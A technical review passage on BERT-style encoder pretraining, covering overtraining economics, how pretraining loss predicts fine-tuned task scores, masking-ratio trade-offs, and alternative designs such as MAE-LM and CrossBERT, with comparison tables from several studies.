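For a model of NeoBERT's size, the scaling law predicts a lower loss at 2 trillion tokens than at 130 billion, so it gives no reason to expect that longer training makes a model worse. "Overtrained" here means only that splitting the same compute differently between parameters and training tokens would have produced a lower loss.

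### When long training pays

Encoders also need compute for fine-tuning and inference, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that smaller models need less of it. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the resulting strategy of training small models on more tokens than the scaling laws recommend. Many developers of decoders do this. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists examples including Llama-2-7B, trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Gemma 2 9B, trained on about 890. These are 14 and 44 times Chinchilla's ratio, so NeoBERT, at 17 to 70 times the best ratio for an encoder, is not unusual.

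Dervishi and colleagues' formula allows a rough estimate of when this strategy pays for an encoder:

1. NeoBERT took 2.9 × 10²¹ operations to train, and the formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.59.
2. An encoder with the best split could reach the same loss with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 56% as many.
3. That encoder would need 3.2 times as many operations per token, both in training and in use.
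4. Running an encoder takes about a third of the operations per token that training does. NeoBERT therefore saves about 1.1 billion operations on every token it processes in use.
5. The extra training cost of 1.3 × 10²¹ operations is recovered after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

A company that labels a few million customer messages will never process that much text, and would use less total compute with the larger encoder. But filtering web text to train a chatbot, one of the uses that Park and colleagues mention, can involve trillions of tokens in a single job. Published encoders also have many users, who all benefit from a single training run. The estimate is approximate because NeoBERT's D/F is 14 times higher than any in the experiments behind the formula. It also assumes that two encoders with the same pretraining loss are equally useful.

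Park and colleagues' long training runs provide a more direct test. Compute-optimal training for their 150-million-parameter encoder would use roughly 20 billion tokens, but its GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores kept improving until 1 to 2 trillion, at least 50 times as many. A developer who stopped at the compute-optimal point would have missed real gains in accuracy at that size. Past 2 trillion tokens, running costs no longer justify more training, because those scores had levelled off.

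## How well pretraining loss predicts task scores

Scaling laws forecast an encoder's pretraining loss, but users care about how well it performs tasks such as finding names or ranking documents. Predicting task scores from loss is much less reliable than forecasting the loss itself. In decoders tested without fine-tuning, loss closely predicts the average score over many tasks but is a poor predictor of scores on single tasks. In fine-tuned encoders up to the size of BERT-Base, scores follow a smooth curve on about half of the tasks. There is little evidence either way for larger fine-tuned encoders.

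### A forecast in two steps

The usual method works like this:

1. Train several small models, fit a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the size and token count of interest.
2. Test the same small models on a task, fit a curve of score against loss, and read off the score at the loss from step 1.

Scores on most tasks start at chance and cannot pass some maximum, so researchers often use an S-shaped curve for step 2:

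score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, b + a is the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and k sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute leaves exactly 75% of the reducible loss, about what Dervishi and colleagues found for encoders. The table covers two invented four-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%. Test A has a maximum of 90%, a k of 12 and a midpoint at a reducible loss of 0.45. Test B has a maximum of 60%, a k of 13.2 and a midpoint at 0.526.

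| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 62.9 | 52.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 79.1 | 57.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 85.3 | 59.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 87.6 | 59.6 |

The loss forecast is exact in every row. But a researcher who had trained only the first three models would see no difference between the two tests, even though the final scores differ by 28 points. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a quarter, but the last one adds only 2.3 points on test A and 0.4 on test B. A score can therefore seem to stop rising while the loss keeps falling, even if the score depends only on the loss.

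In Park and colleagues' long runs, the loss kept falling after GLUE scores had levelled off. By Dervishi and colleagues' formula, going from 2 trillion to 8.8 trillion tokens should lower the loss by about 0.07, and going from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters by about 0.24. That increase in size raised GLUE by 2.9 points. If the score depended only on the loss, and roughly linearly over this range, the extra tokens should have added about 0.8 points to the smaller encoder's score, or 0.5 if repeated text was worth much less than new text. Park and colleagues saw no such gain, but a gain that small would have been barely detectable. The runs show that more tokens brought no measurable benefit, but they are weaker evidence that scores have stopped following the loss.

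### Averages over many tasks

The best case for the two-step forecast comes from decoders. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 of them, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web corpora. For step 2 they used

error = ε − κ × e^(−γL)

where ε, κ and γ are constants fitted to the data. This resembles the lower half of the S-curve. The error falls faster and faster as the loss declines, so the formula has no room for a score that flattens out while the loss is still improving.

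They fitted the second step to only six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter decoder that took 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |
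| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 80% | 26% | 82% |

The average score across tasks is far easier to predict than scores on single tasks, presumably because the errors on single tasks partly cancel out. Accurate prediction also required a fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter decoder, the error on the RedPajama average grew from 0.05% to 10.6%.

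Gadre and colleagues' choice of tasks also made scores easier to predict. From 46 candidates, they kept the 17 on which at least one decoder with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This removed tasks still on the flat first part of the S-curve, where forecasting is hardest. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but a forecaster may need predictions for the tasks it excludes. They also tested every decoder without fine-tuning, and describe the effect of long pretraining on fine-tuned models as an open question.

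### Fine-tuned encoders up to BERT-Base

In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) pretrained eight small encoders on Wikipedia. The encoders had one to eight layers and about 10,000 to 6 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary table. They fine-tuned each encoder five times per task, with settings tuned separately for each size. They then used the results to predict the score of a BERT-Base more than ten times larger than the largest of the eight.

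They predicted error directly from the number of parameters, N, rather than from the loss. For these models the two approaches are nearly equivalent, because pretraining loss followed a power law in N almost perfectly. If the loss is proportional to N⁻ᵖ and the error to N⁻ᵠ, then the error is proportional to the loss raised to the power q/p.

In the table, R² measures how closely the small models' errors follow a power law, with 1 for a perfect fit.

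| Task | R² | Predicted BERT-Base score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (every question has an answer) | 0.998 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| MNLI | 0.971 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| QNLI | 0.965 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | 0.951 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| RACE | 0.916 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| CoLA | 0.845 | 30.5 | 36.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.797 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| MRPC | 0.763 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.749 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

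On the four tasks with the best fit, the predictions were within about two points. On the next four they were 4 to 9 points too low, so BERT-Base's scores rose above the trend from smaller encoders instead of levelling off. The predictions were probably too low because the smallest encoders scored close to chance, which made the fitted line too shallow. On MRPC, for example, only encoders with at least four layers did significantly better than guessing. Leaving out the single-layer encoder improved the fit on MRPC, RACE and SQuAD 2.0, though the predictions stayed too low. The close prediction on BoolQ means little, because always giving the more common answer scores 62 and the scores did not rise consistently with size.

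Ivgi and colleagues also suspect that a shortage of labelled data contributes to poor fits. CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ, which all fitted poorly, each have fewer than 10,000 training examples. SQuAD 2.0 has plenty of examples, but its unanswerable questions seem to weaken the fit. When the team scored the same encoders on the answerable questions only, R² rose from 0.797 to 0.915.

Careless fine-tuning of small models can make forecasts for larger ones too optimistic. When Ivgi and colleagues used BERT-Base's fine-tuning settings at every size, the small encoders scored below their potential on SQuAD 1.1. The R² of the fitted line dropped from 0.998 to 0.83, and its slope steepened from −0.22 to −0.30. Extrapolating a line that is too steep overestimates how well larger models will score. A researcher who then trained a larger encoder might interpret its lower-than-predicted score as a slowdown,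 even though the gap came entirely from badly tuned small models.

The loss curve was useful for detecting encoders that had not trained for long enough. In several cases an encoder finished training with a higher loss than expected from the other sizes, and when Ivgi and colleagues trained it for longer, its loss reached the expected value. But their largest encoder was BERT-Base, so we can't tell from their results whether scores keep following the curve at larger sizes.

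### How often single tasks follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted score against loss for each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had considered. Scores closely followed a simple trend on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, stayed at chance before jumping, or had too much noise or too little trend to be predictable.

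The 39% depends on which tasks and models are in the sample. It includes the 29 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had set aside, many of which were too hard for small decoders, and scores stuck at chance can't show how performance changes once a model can do the task. The low figure is still a reason not to assume that a task chosen in advance will follow a scaling law. The share of close fits was similar for Ivgi and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders, at four of nine tasks, although the criteria differ.

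Lourie and colleagues found that the trend can also change with the text used to measure the loss. When they measured it on web text, decoders trained on the C4 and RedPajama corpora fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured it on code, the C4 decoders seemed to do much better than the RedPajama decoders at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which corpus looked better. Park and colleagues measured validation loss on Wikipedia articles, so a different validation text might have shown a different relation between loss and scores.

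Small differences in set-up also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved smoothly in another team's, which offered more answer choices. The other team saw no trend on BoolQ, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better measurement and fitting methods could make these forecasts more reliable.

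### Equal losses with unequal scores

Even a perfect curve would fail if two models with the same loss had different scores. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that this happens with masked language models. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, so they generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate, including random grammars and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They then trained models until the loss was almost as low as it could go, and found three ways to change task accuracy while the loss stayed the same:

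- Further training kept raising accuracy after the loss had settled. A model with 235 million parameters kept getting better at QNLI in this way.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
- Models trained with an extra objective, designed to spoil their usefulness on other tasks, did worse than normally trained ones.

Probes trained on the frozen encoders also showed the differences, so fine-tuning did not create them. Liu, Xie and colleagues link them to the shape of the loss surface around the final weights.

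In the first of these cases, scores rise while the loss stays flat, the reverse of what Park and colleagues saw. An encoder can therefore keep improving after its loss stops falling. This may matter little for today's encoders, though, because the effect is clearest when the loss is near its minimum, and Liu, Xie and colleagues say that reaching that point on real text takes too much compute.

The largest body of evidence for scores that level off comes from image models. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* pools more than 4,800 experiments with models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. The models learned from labelled pictures, so the study uses accuracy on the pretraining task in place of loss. As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on most other tasks rose more and more slowly. According to the fitted curves, even a model with perfect pretraining accuracy would score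 well below 100% on those tasks. An earlier study had found a straight-line relationship, probably because it covered a narrower range of accuracies.

Scores on the same task levelled off at different values for the two pretraining datasets. Mislabelled test pictures cannot explain the difference, because the test was the same, so the limit must depend partly on how well the pretraining data suits the task. If the same holds for text, an encoder whose score has levelled off with one pretraining corpus might score higher with another.

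However, the comparison with fine-tuned encoders is loose. Most of the image scores come from linear classifiers trained on frozen features with 1 to 25 labelled pictures per class. The study reports the same pattern with full fine-tuning, but on only 1,000 examples per task. It also pools models that researchers had trained for other purposes, and many of those researchers had probably tuned their settings for one popular benchmark.

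In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), longer training and larger size had different effects on encoders that learn from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, by filling in masked stretches of signal. Between the 29th and 49th pass over the data, the loss of an encoder with 46 million parameters fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average fine-tuned score on 23 tasks also fell, from 59.1% to 57.1%. The drop in score is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the 29th pass was the best of the points tested. Some of the fall in loss could come from memorising the training recordings. Larger encoders still did better after fine-tuning, with an increase from 6 million to 369 million parameters raising the average score by 1.6 to 2.7 points on each of three collections of recordings.

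### An encoder and a decoder after the same fine-tuning

Park and colleagues argue that an encoder's fine-tuned scores, unlike a decoder's task scores, do not track its pretraining loss. For decoders they cite Gadre and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning. Almost all the evidence for a difference after fine-tuning therefore comes from one experiment by Park and colleagues, which compared their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with SmolLM2, another team's 1.7-billion-parameter decoder.

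Both models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and BoolQ, at several points in pretraining. The decoder predicted the next token after "Answer:", and the encoder filled in a mask symbol in the same place. For most of the tests, the option letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. With five solved examples before each question and no fine-tuning, both models improved as pretraining went on, and the decoder's accuracy rose sharply at one stage. After instruction tuning on about 480,000 short-answer examples from FLAN, a public collection, the encoder levelled off and the decoder kept improving.

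The experiment has several weaknesses as a comparison of designs:

- The two models trained on different text. Park and colleagues mention SmolLM2 as a case in which developers add more high-quality text towards the end of training, while their encoder had the same mixture throughout. Some of the decoder's late improvement may come from better text.
- FLAN made up 2.2% of the encoder's pretraining mixture, or about 44 billion tokens in a run of 2 trillion. The instruction tuning covered fewer than 0.4 billion tokens. It may have taught the encoder very little, and if SmolLM2 had not already trained on such material, the same tuning was a much bigger change for the decoder.
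- They used one learning rate for all the tuning. On GLUE, by contrast, they tried six for every encoder and kept the best.
- The format suits a decoder. With the mask at the very end, an encoder has no words to the right of it to use.

The format cannot explain everything, because the encoder also levelled off on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, which suit encoders well. The experiment did not include the reverse check of fine-tuning SmolLM2 on GLUE at the same points in its training. Since GLUE leaves little room for improvement, a decoder might level off there too.

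Even if the comparison is fair, it covers a limited range of tokens. The two-input scaling law implies that any model of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more text, so SmolLM2's curve can show at most that this decoder reaches that point later than this encoder.

The rise in the encoder's few-shot accuracy may not reflect growing knowledge either. Park and colleagues suggest that the mix of training text changes which tokens a model tends to predict, and therefore its apparent few-shot ability, but has little effect on what fine-tuning can use. Longer pretraining could similarly make the encoder better at answering with a letter.

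### Decoders that also level off

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *EvoLM* that decoders' scores can level off much earlier than SmolLM2's. They pretrained decoders of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens, and fully decayed the learning rate in every run. The 1-billion-parameter decoder's average on standard multiple-choice and sentence-completion tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but gained less than another point by 160 billion. They put the levelling-off point at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

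They then trained the decoders on 50 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 solved maths problems. In some cases they also added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows how often the 1-billion-parameter decoder's most common answer in 16 attempts was correct.

| Test and training after pretraining | 80 billion tokens | 160 billion | 320 billion |
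|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuning only | 14.1 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| Maths, with reinforcement learning | 21.4 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Other reasoning, fine-tuning only | 24.6 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Other reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 31.6 | 29.9 |

Qi and colleagues describe performance as saturated after 80 billion tokens. That fits the reasoning tests on code, logic, tables and commonsense, where some scores fell. It fits the maths results less well, because accuracy with reinforcement learning was still rising by 1 to 2.5 points per doubling, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns.

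Larger models still did better once they were trained on enough text. With 80 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter decoder did slightly worse on maths than the smaller one. With 160 billion, it scored 34.8 after reinforcement learning, while the smaller one scored 22.5. Park and colleagues' larger encoders also levelled off at higher scores.

Park and colleagues' encoders kept improving for longer, relative to their size, than these decoders. The encoders levelled off at 1 to 2 trillion tokens, about 800 to 1,500 tokens per parameter for the larger encoder and 7,000 to 13,000 for the smaller. If 160 tokens per parameter were a general limit for decoders, SmolLM2 would have levelled off at about 0.3 trillion tokens, but it kept improving well past that. The levelling-off point evidently depends on the training text, the tests and the fine-tuning, so comparing one encoder with one decoder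 gives weak evidence about the two designs.

### Forecasts that use more than the average loss

Newer methods try to improve the second step by giving the forecaster more information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that two models can have the same average loss even if one is slightly wrong about most tokens and the other is badly wrong about a few. They therefore replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network, itself a BERT-style encoder. It takes the probability that a language model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text, along with that model's accuracy on the task so far, and predicts a range of likely future accuracies.

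Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on 144 public pretraining runs with results on 66 tasks, then gave it the first fifth of each new run and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The comparison favoured the S-curves because they were given the true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss into task scores.

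Among simpler versions of the network, one that used only past accuracies had lower error on eight of ten standard tests than one that also used the average loss. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. Scores already available from a run therefore seem to be a better guide for forecasting than the average loss. Some tasks remained hard to predict for every version. On BoolQ, the full network was off by 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from always predicting the average accuracy in the training data.

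The network's training data came from decoders tested without fine-tuning. A version for encoders would need fine-tuned scores from many points in many pretraining runs, which would take a lot of compute to collect. A single encoder's GLUE score takes more than 900 fine-tuning runs with the search over settings that Park and colleagues describe.

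## Explanations that blame the training objective or the network's design

Park and colleagues' encoders stopped improving on fine-tuned tasks after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and nobody has established why. Researchers have blamed the share of tokens masked during pretraining, the mask symbol, the use of the same layers to represent text and fill in missing words, and masked language modelling itself.

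The masking ratio is the best-supported explanation, since altering it changed the GLUE score of a fully trained encoder by two points. The evidence that the network's design is to blame comes mostly from experiments with frozen features, and unstable training may explain much of that evidence. Replaced-token detection helps with some classification tasks but makes an encoder very poor at search.

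### How much text to hide

A higher masking ratio gives an encoder more predictions to learn from in each passage, but less context for each prediction. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, separated the two effects by varying the share of tokens hidden and the share predicted independently:

| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
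| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Performance improves with more predictions but falls when more text is hidden. The improvement in the last row requires more computation, because predicting 40% of the tokens while hiding only 5% at a time means processing each passage eight times. In ordinary masked language modelling, the shares of tokens hidden and predicted are equal, so the best masking ratio depends on how long training lasts. On 100 billion tokens, an encoder makes 50 billion predictions at 50% masking but only 6 billion at 6%, and the second encoder may have more to gain from further training.

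Most earlier studies used budgets of that size or smaller. Wettig and colleagues, using a short training recipe, found that the best masking ratio was 15% for an encoder of 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. At the largest size, 40% masking beat 15% by 0.3 points on MNLI and 1.8 on SQuAD 1.1. Even with 80% of the text masked, the encoder reached 80.8% on MNLI, compared with 61.5% without pretraining.

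Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained encoders of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They found no single best masking ratio between 20% and 50%, though larger encoders tended to perform better with more masking, and retrieval improved with more masking at every size. *Avey-B* (2026) similarly reports that most tasks peaked at 20% to 30% masking and retrieval at 50%.

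Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with much longer training, using more tokens for the encoders with lower masking ratios to make up for their slower learning. The table covers their 150-million-parameter encoders. The number of predictions is the token count times the masking ratio.

| Masking ratio | Training tokens (trillions) | Predictions (trillions) | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
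| 6% | 5 | 0.3 | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 15% | 2 | 0.3 | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 87.5 | 45.0 |

Lower masking rates improved classification but worsened search. The first three encoders predicted the same number of masked tokens during training, so the number of predictions cannot explain their different GLUE scores. The 6% encoder processed five times as much text as the 30% encoder, but the long runs suggest that more text at 30% would have added little.

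Larger encoders showed the same trade-off. Raising the masking rate from 15% to 50% lowered GLUE by 0.6 points at 380 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.3 billion, and raised BEIR by 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. Contrary to the earlier studies, more masking did not improve classification in the larger encoders.

Park and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training length, and one of Wettig and colleagues' checks supports this explanation. When Wettig and colleagues trained for more than four times as many steps, or used RoBERTa's more compute-intensive recipe, masking 40% of tokens worked only about as well as masking 15%.

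The encoder trained with 6% masking took five times the compute of the one trained with 50% masking to gain two GLUE points. Using the same compute to train a larger encoder would add roughly as much, but a lower masking ratio doesn't make the encoder slower to run.

It is less clear why search benefits from more masking. Park and colleagues found that passage vectors spread over more independent directions as the masking ratio rose, which could make passages easier to tell apart. They then trained an encoder at 6% masking with an added penalty that pushed the vectors apart. Its BEIR score rose, but not by as much as raising the masking ratio to 50% would have achieved, and its GLUE score fell. The spread of the vectors therefore explains at most part of the benefit to search.

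### Two output heads and a larger teacher

The output head is the layer that predicts the masked tokens during pretraining. Park and colleagues noticed that heads trained at 6% and 50% masking had clearly different structures, while the vectors for the input tokens were almost identical. They suspected that a single head trained at both ratios would send conflicting gradients into the encoder.

To test this, they mixed passages with 5% and 50% masking in every batch, four to one, and gave each ratio its own head. They also tried simpler ways of combining ratios:

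| Masking during pretraining, 150 million parameters | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at first, then falling to 6% | 88.8 | 43.9 |
| Random ratio between 5% and 50% | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Mixture of 5% and 50%, one head | 88.9 | 44.7 |
| Mixture of 5% and 50%, two heads | 89.4 | 45.1 |

The second head added 0.5 points on GLUE and 0.4 on BEIR, gains small enough that chance could matter in single runs. The resulting encoder avoided the trade-off, doing about as well on GLUE as the one trained at a 6% ratio and about as well on BEIR as the one trained at 50%.

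The benefit of distillation, which trains a smaller encoder to imitate a larger "teacher", also depended on the masking ratio. Park and colleagues got their 0.6-point GLUE gain from distillation at 380 million parameters with 15% masking, while BEIR stayed at 46.0. With 50% masking, GLUE stayed at 89.6 and BEIR fell from 47.2 to 46.5. They suspect that the teacher's predictions carry little useful information when half the text is missing.

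The final UltraBERT models therefore use both heads, but imitate the teacher only on passages with 5% masking. The 150-million-parameter version scores 89.5 on GLUE and 45.2 on BEIR, 0.1 points higher on each than the two-head encoder without a teacher. The 380-million-parameter version scores 91.0 and 47.7. At that size, the best scores from training with a single masking ratio, either 15% or 50%, were 90.2 on GLUE and 47.2 on BEIR.

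### Dimensions reserved for the mask symbol

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, argue that pretraining with a symbol absent from ordinary text wastes part of every vector:

1. At the input, all hidden positions hold the same mask vector plus information about position, so their vectors differ little.
2. By the last layer, those vectors have to support predictions of many different words, so they must spread over many directions.
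3. At some layer, some of these directions lie outside the ones that real tokens use.
4. Text without mask symbols leaves those directions idle, so the encoder represents real words with fewer dimensions than it has.

The proof of step 3 covers only attention. It shows that if real tokens used all the same directions as the mask symbols, repeated attention would push every vector towards a single direction, which contradicts step 2. Real transformers also have feed-forward networks and residual connections, and the residual connections work against this effect by adding the original vector to attention's output.

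Meng and colleagues also measured the effect in RoBERTa-Base. They needed fewer directions to capture 90% of the variation in its vectors for ordinary text than for text with mask symbols, especially in deeper layers. This fits the argument, but adding any distinctive group of vectors to a collection can raise the number of directions needed.

Retraining the encoder without the mask symbol is a better test. In MAE-LM, the encoder receives only the visible tokens. A four-layer decoder takes the encoder's output, with mask symbols inserted at the missing positions, and predicts the missing tokens. Unlike a chatbot's decoder, it can attend in both directions. Only the encoder is kept after pretraining.

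| Size and training text | GLUE, RoBERTa | GLUE, MAE-LM | SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0, MAE-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16 GB | 85.2 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| Base, 160 GB | 86.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Large, 160 GB | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because Meng and colleagues trained both models themselves with the same settings. Half of the GLUE gain in that row comes from the unstable RTE task, but MNLI also rose by 1.3 points. The other rows use RoBERTa's published scores, so other differences in training may contribute to the gaps. The large MAE-LM was trained on half as many passages as RoBERTa.

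Variations on the first row support the explanation only in part:

- Adding the decoder while leaving mask symbols in the encoder gave 85.1 on GLUE, so the decoder alone does not help.
- In another version, the encoder still processed mask symbols, but the decoder replaced its vectors at those positions with fresh ones. This scored 85.9, so most of the gain survived with the symbol present. Meng and colleagues take this as support, because training no longer pushes the encoder to put information into the mask vectors.
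- Without mask symbols in the encoder but with a six-layer decoder, the score was 84.8, below ordinary training. The benefit evidently depends on the size of the decoder too.

Meng and colleagues also found that 40% masking was no better than 15%. They trained for longer than Wettig and colleagues did in their main experiments, so this is further evidence that heavy masking has an advantage only in short runs.

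### Separating the encoder from the predictor

The team behind the compute-optimal encoder study put the blame on what they call BERT's flat design, in which one stack of layers both represents the text and reconstructs the missing words. In their 2026 follow-up, Dervishi and colleagues argue that the later layers become so specialised in reconstruction that their output is less useful for anything else. Their alternative, CrossBERT, gives reconstruction to a separate predictor:

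1. The training program splits each passage's tokens at random into two halves.
2. The encoder, which has 28 layers, processes each half without information from the other.
3. A six-layer predictor receives mask symbols marking the positions of the missing tokens. These positions can draw information from the encoder's output, but not from one another.
4. The predictor reconstructs each half from the other, so every token yields a prediction.

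MAE-LM had already removed masked tokens from the encoder and left reconstruction to a small second network before CrossBERT, which Dervishi and colleagues describe as the first masked autoencoder for text to their knowledge. CrossBERT's main additions are the use of both halves and the stricter separation inside the predictor. It also trains 1.7 times as fast as their BERT.

A modern BERT, a CrossBERT and an ELECTRA were trained on 50 billion tokens, with the same corpus, tokeniser and encoder design. The MTEB figures are averages over datasets.

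| Test | BERT | CrossBERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, fine-tuned | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| GLUE, linear probe on frozen encoder | 67.4 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| MTEB, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| MTEB, frozen encoder | 42.1 | 53.6 | 22.4 |
| MTEB retrieval only, frozen encoder | 19.2 | 40.7 | 0.0 |

BERT and CrossBERT perform about equally after fine-tuning. CrossBERT's small lead on GLUE comes from CoLA, and without that task BERT is 0.1 points ahead. This weakens the argument that the mask symbol hurts BERT, because CrossBERT's encoder never processes the symbol and yet scores almost no higher. However, CrossBERT used 40% less compute and a higher masking ratio, which could have hidden a modest gain.

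CrossBERT far outperforms BERT when the encoder is frozen. It leads by the same 6.4 points on the GLUE probe when both models use a 20% masking ratio, so its higher ratio does not explain the lead. On MTEB, the encoder's weights stay fixed while a few added attention layers learn from search data. CrossBERT's predictor supplies the starting weights for those layers, which gives it a head start. On the newer version of MTEB, this head start was worth 3 points, but CrossBERT still led BERT by 7.8 points without it.

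### Frozen features that worsened as BERT grew

Dervishi and colleagues trained eight BERT-style encoders with 77 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using more training text for larger models. Compute budgets ranged from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. When they fine-tuned the whole network, MTEB scores kept improving with scale. When they froze the encoder, scores fell sharply above 500 million parameters, and the two largest encoders did worse than the smallest.

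Fine-tuned scores show no sign of a size limit for BERT, but someone who tested only frozen features would conclude that there is one near 500 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues suspected in 2018 that frozen features hide the benefit of larger models, and this sweep is a much stronger example than any they had.

CrossBERT's frozen scores rose throughout the sweep and stayed within about a point of its fine-tuned scores. At the largest sizes, frozen CrossBERT began to outscore fully fine-tuned BERT on MTEB. If the large BERT models had trained properly, the separate predictor would also be useful to people who fine-tune.

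### Whether the flat design is to blame

If the last layers are too specialised, earlier layers should give better features. Dervishi and colleagues tested this with probes at several depths. For a BERT with 239 million parameters, using features from three layers before the last raised the GLUE probe score from 67.4 to 70.2, a gain of less than half of CrossBERT's lead. For the 1.2-billion-parameter BERT, the last layer scored 64.6 and the best layer tested scored 66.6. The larger encoder was worse than the smaller one even when each used its best layer, so specialised last layers cannot be the main reason for the decline.

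Other flat encoders are a bigger problem for the explanation. On the same GLUE probe, NeoBERT scored 58.7, ModernBERT 71.2, ELECTRA 76.9 and DeBERTaV3 81.3. The last two beat CrossBERT's 73.8. DeBERTaV3 had more compute and different training text, but ELECTRA shared CrossBERT's corpus, tokeniser and encoder design. ELECTRA used 1.8 times as much compute as CrossBERT, and its objective suits CoLA unusually well, but it still leads CrossBERT by 2 points without CoLA.

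Unstable training is a rival explanation for the decline. The large BERT runs had loss spikes, sudden jumps in the error during training, and Dervishi and colleagues reran some of the largest models with different settings:

| Encoder | GLUE linear probe |
|---|---|
| BERT, 1 billion parameters, standard settings | 63.0 |
| BERT, 1 billion, changed settings | 64.6 |
| BERT, 2 billion, changed settings | 72.2 |
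| ELECTRA, 1 billion, standard settings | 66.5 |
| ELECTRA, 1 billion, changed settings | 80.4 |
| CrossBERT, 1 billion | 81.0 |

New settings raised ELECTRA's score by 13.9 points, almost to CrossBERT's level, so a flat encoder with a billion parameters can have good frozen features. BERT gained much less, and changing the random seeds, learning rate and batch size did not fix its low score. But the 2-billion-parameter BERT scored well above both smaller ones, so BERT's frozen features do not simply get worse with size. CrossBERT also needed adjustment, and at 2 billion parameters it trained successfully only after the team reduced the spread of its starting weights.

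The training settings may also have favoured CrossBERT in the main sweep. Dervishi and colleagues searched for CrossBERT's best learning rates and batch sizes, but took BERT's from their earlier study. The sweep's 334-million-parameter BERT used almost the same compute as the 239-million-parameter BERT in the single-size comparison, but twice the learning rate. Frozen BERT scored near zero on retrieval throughout the sweep but about 20 in the single-size comparison, so its frozen features may be very sensitive to these settings.

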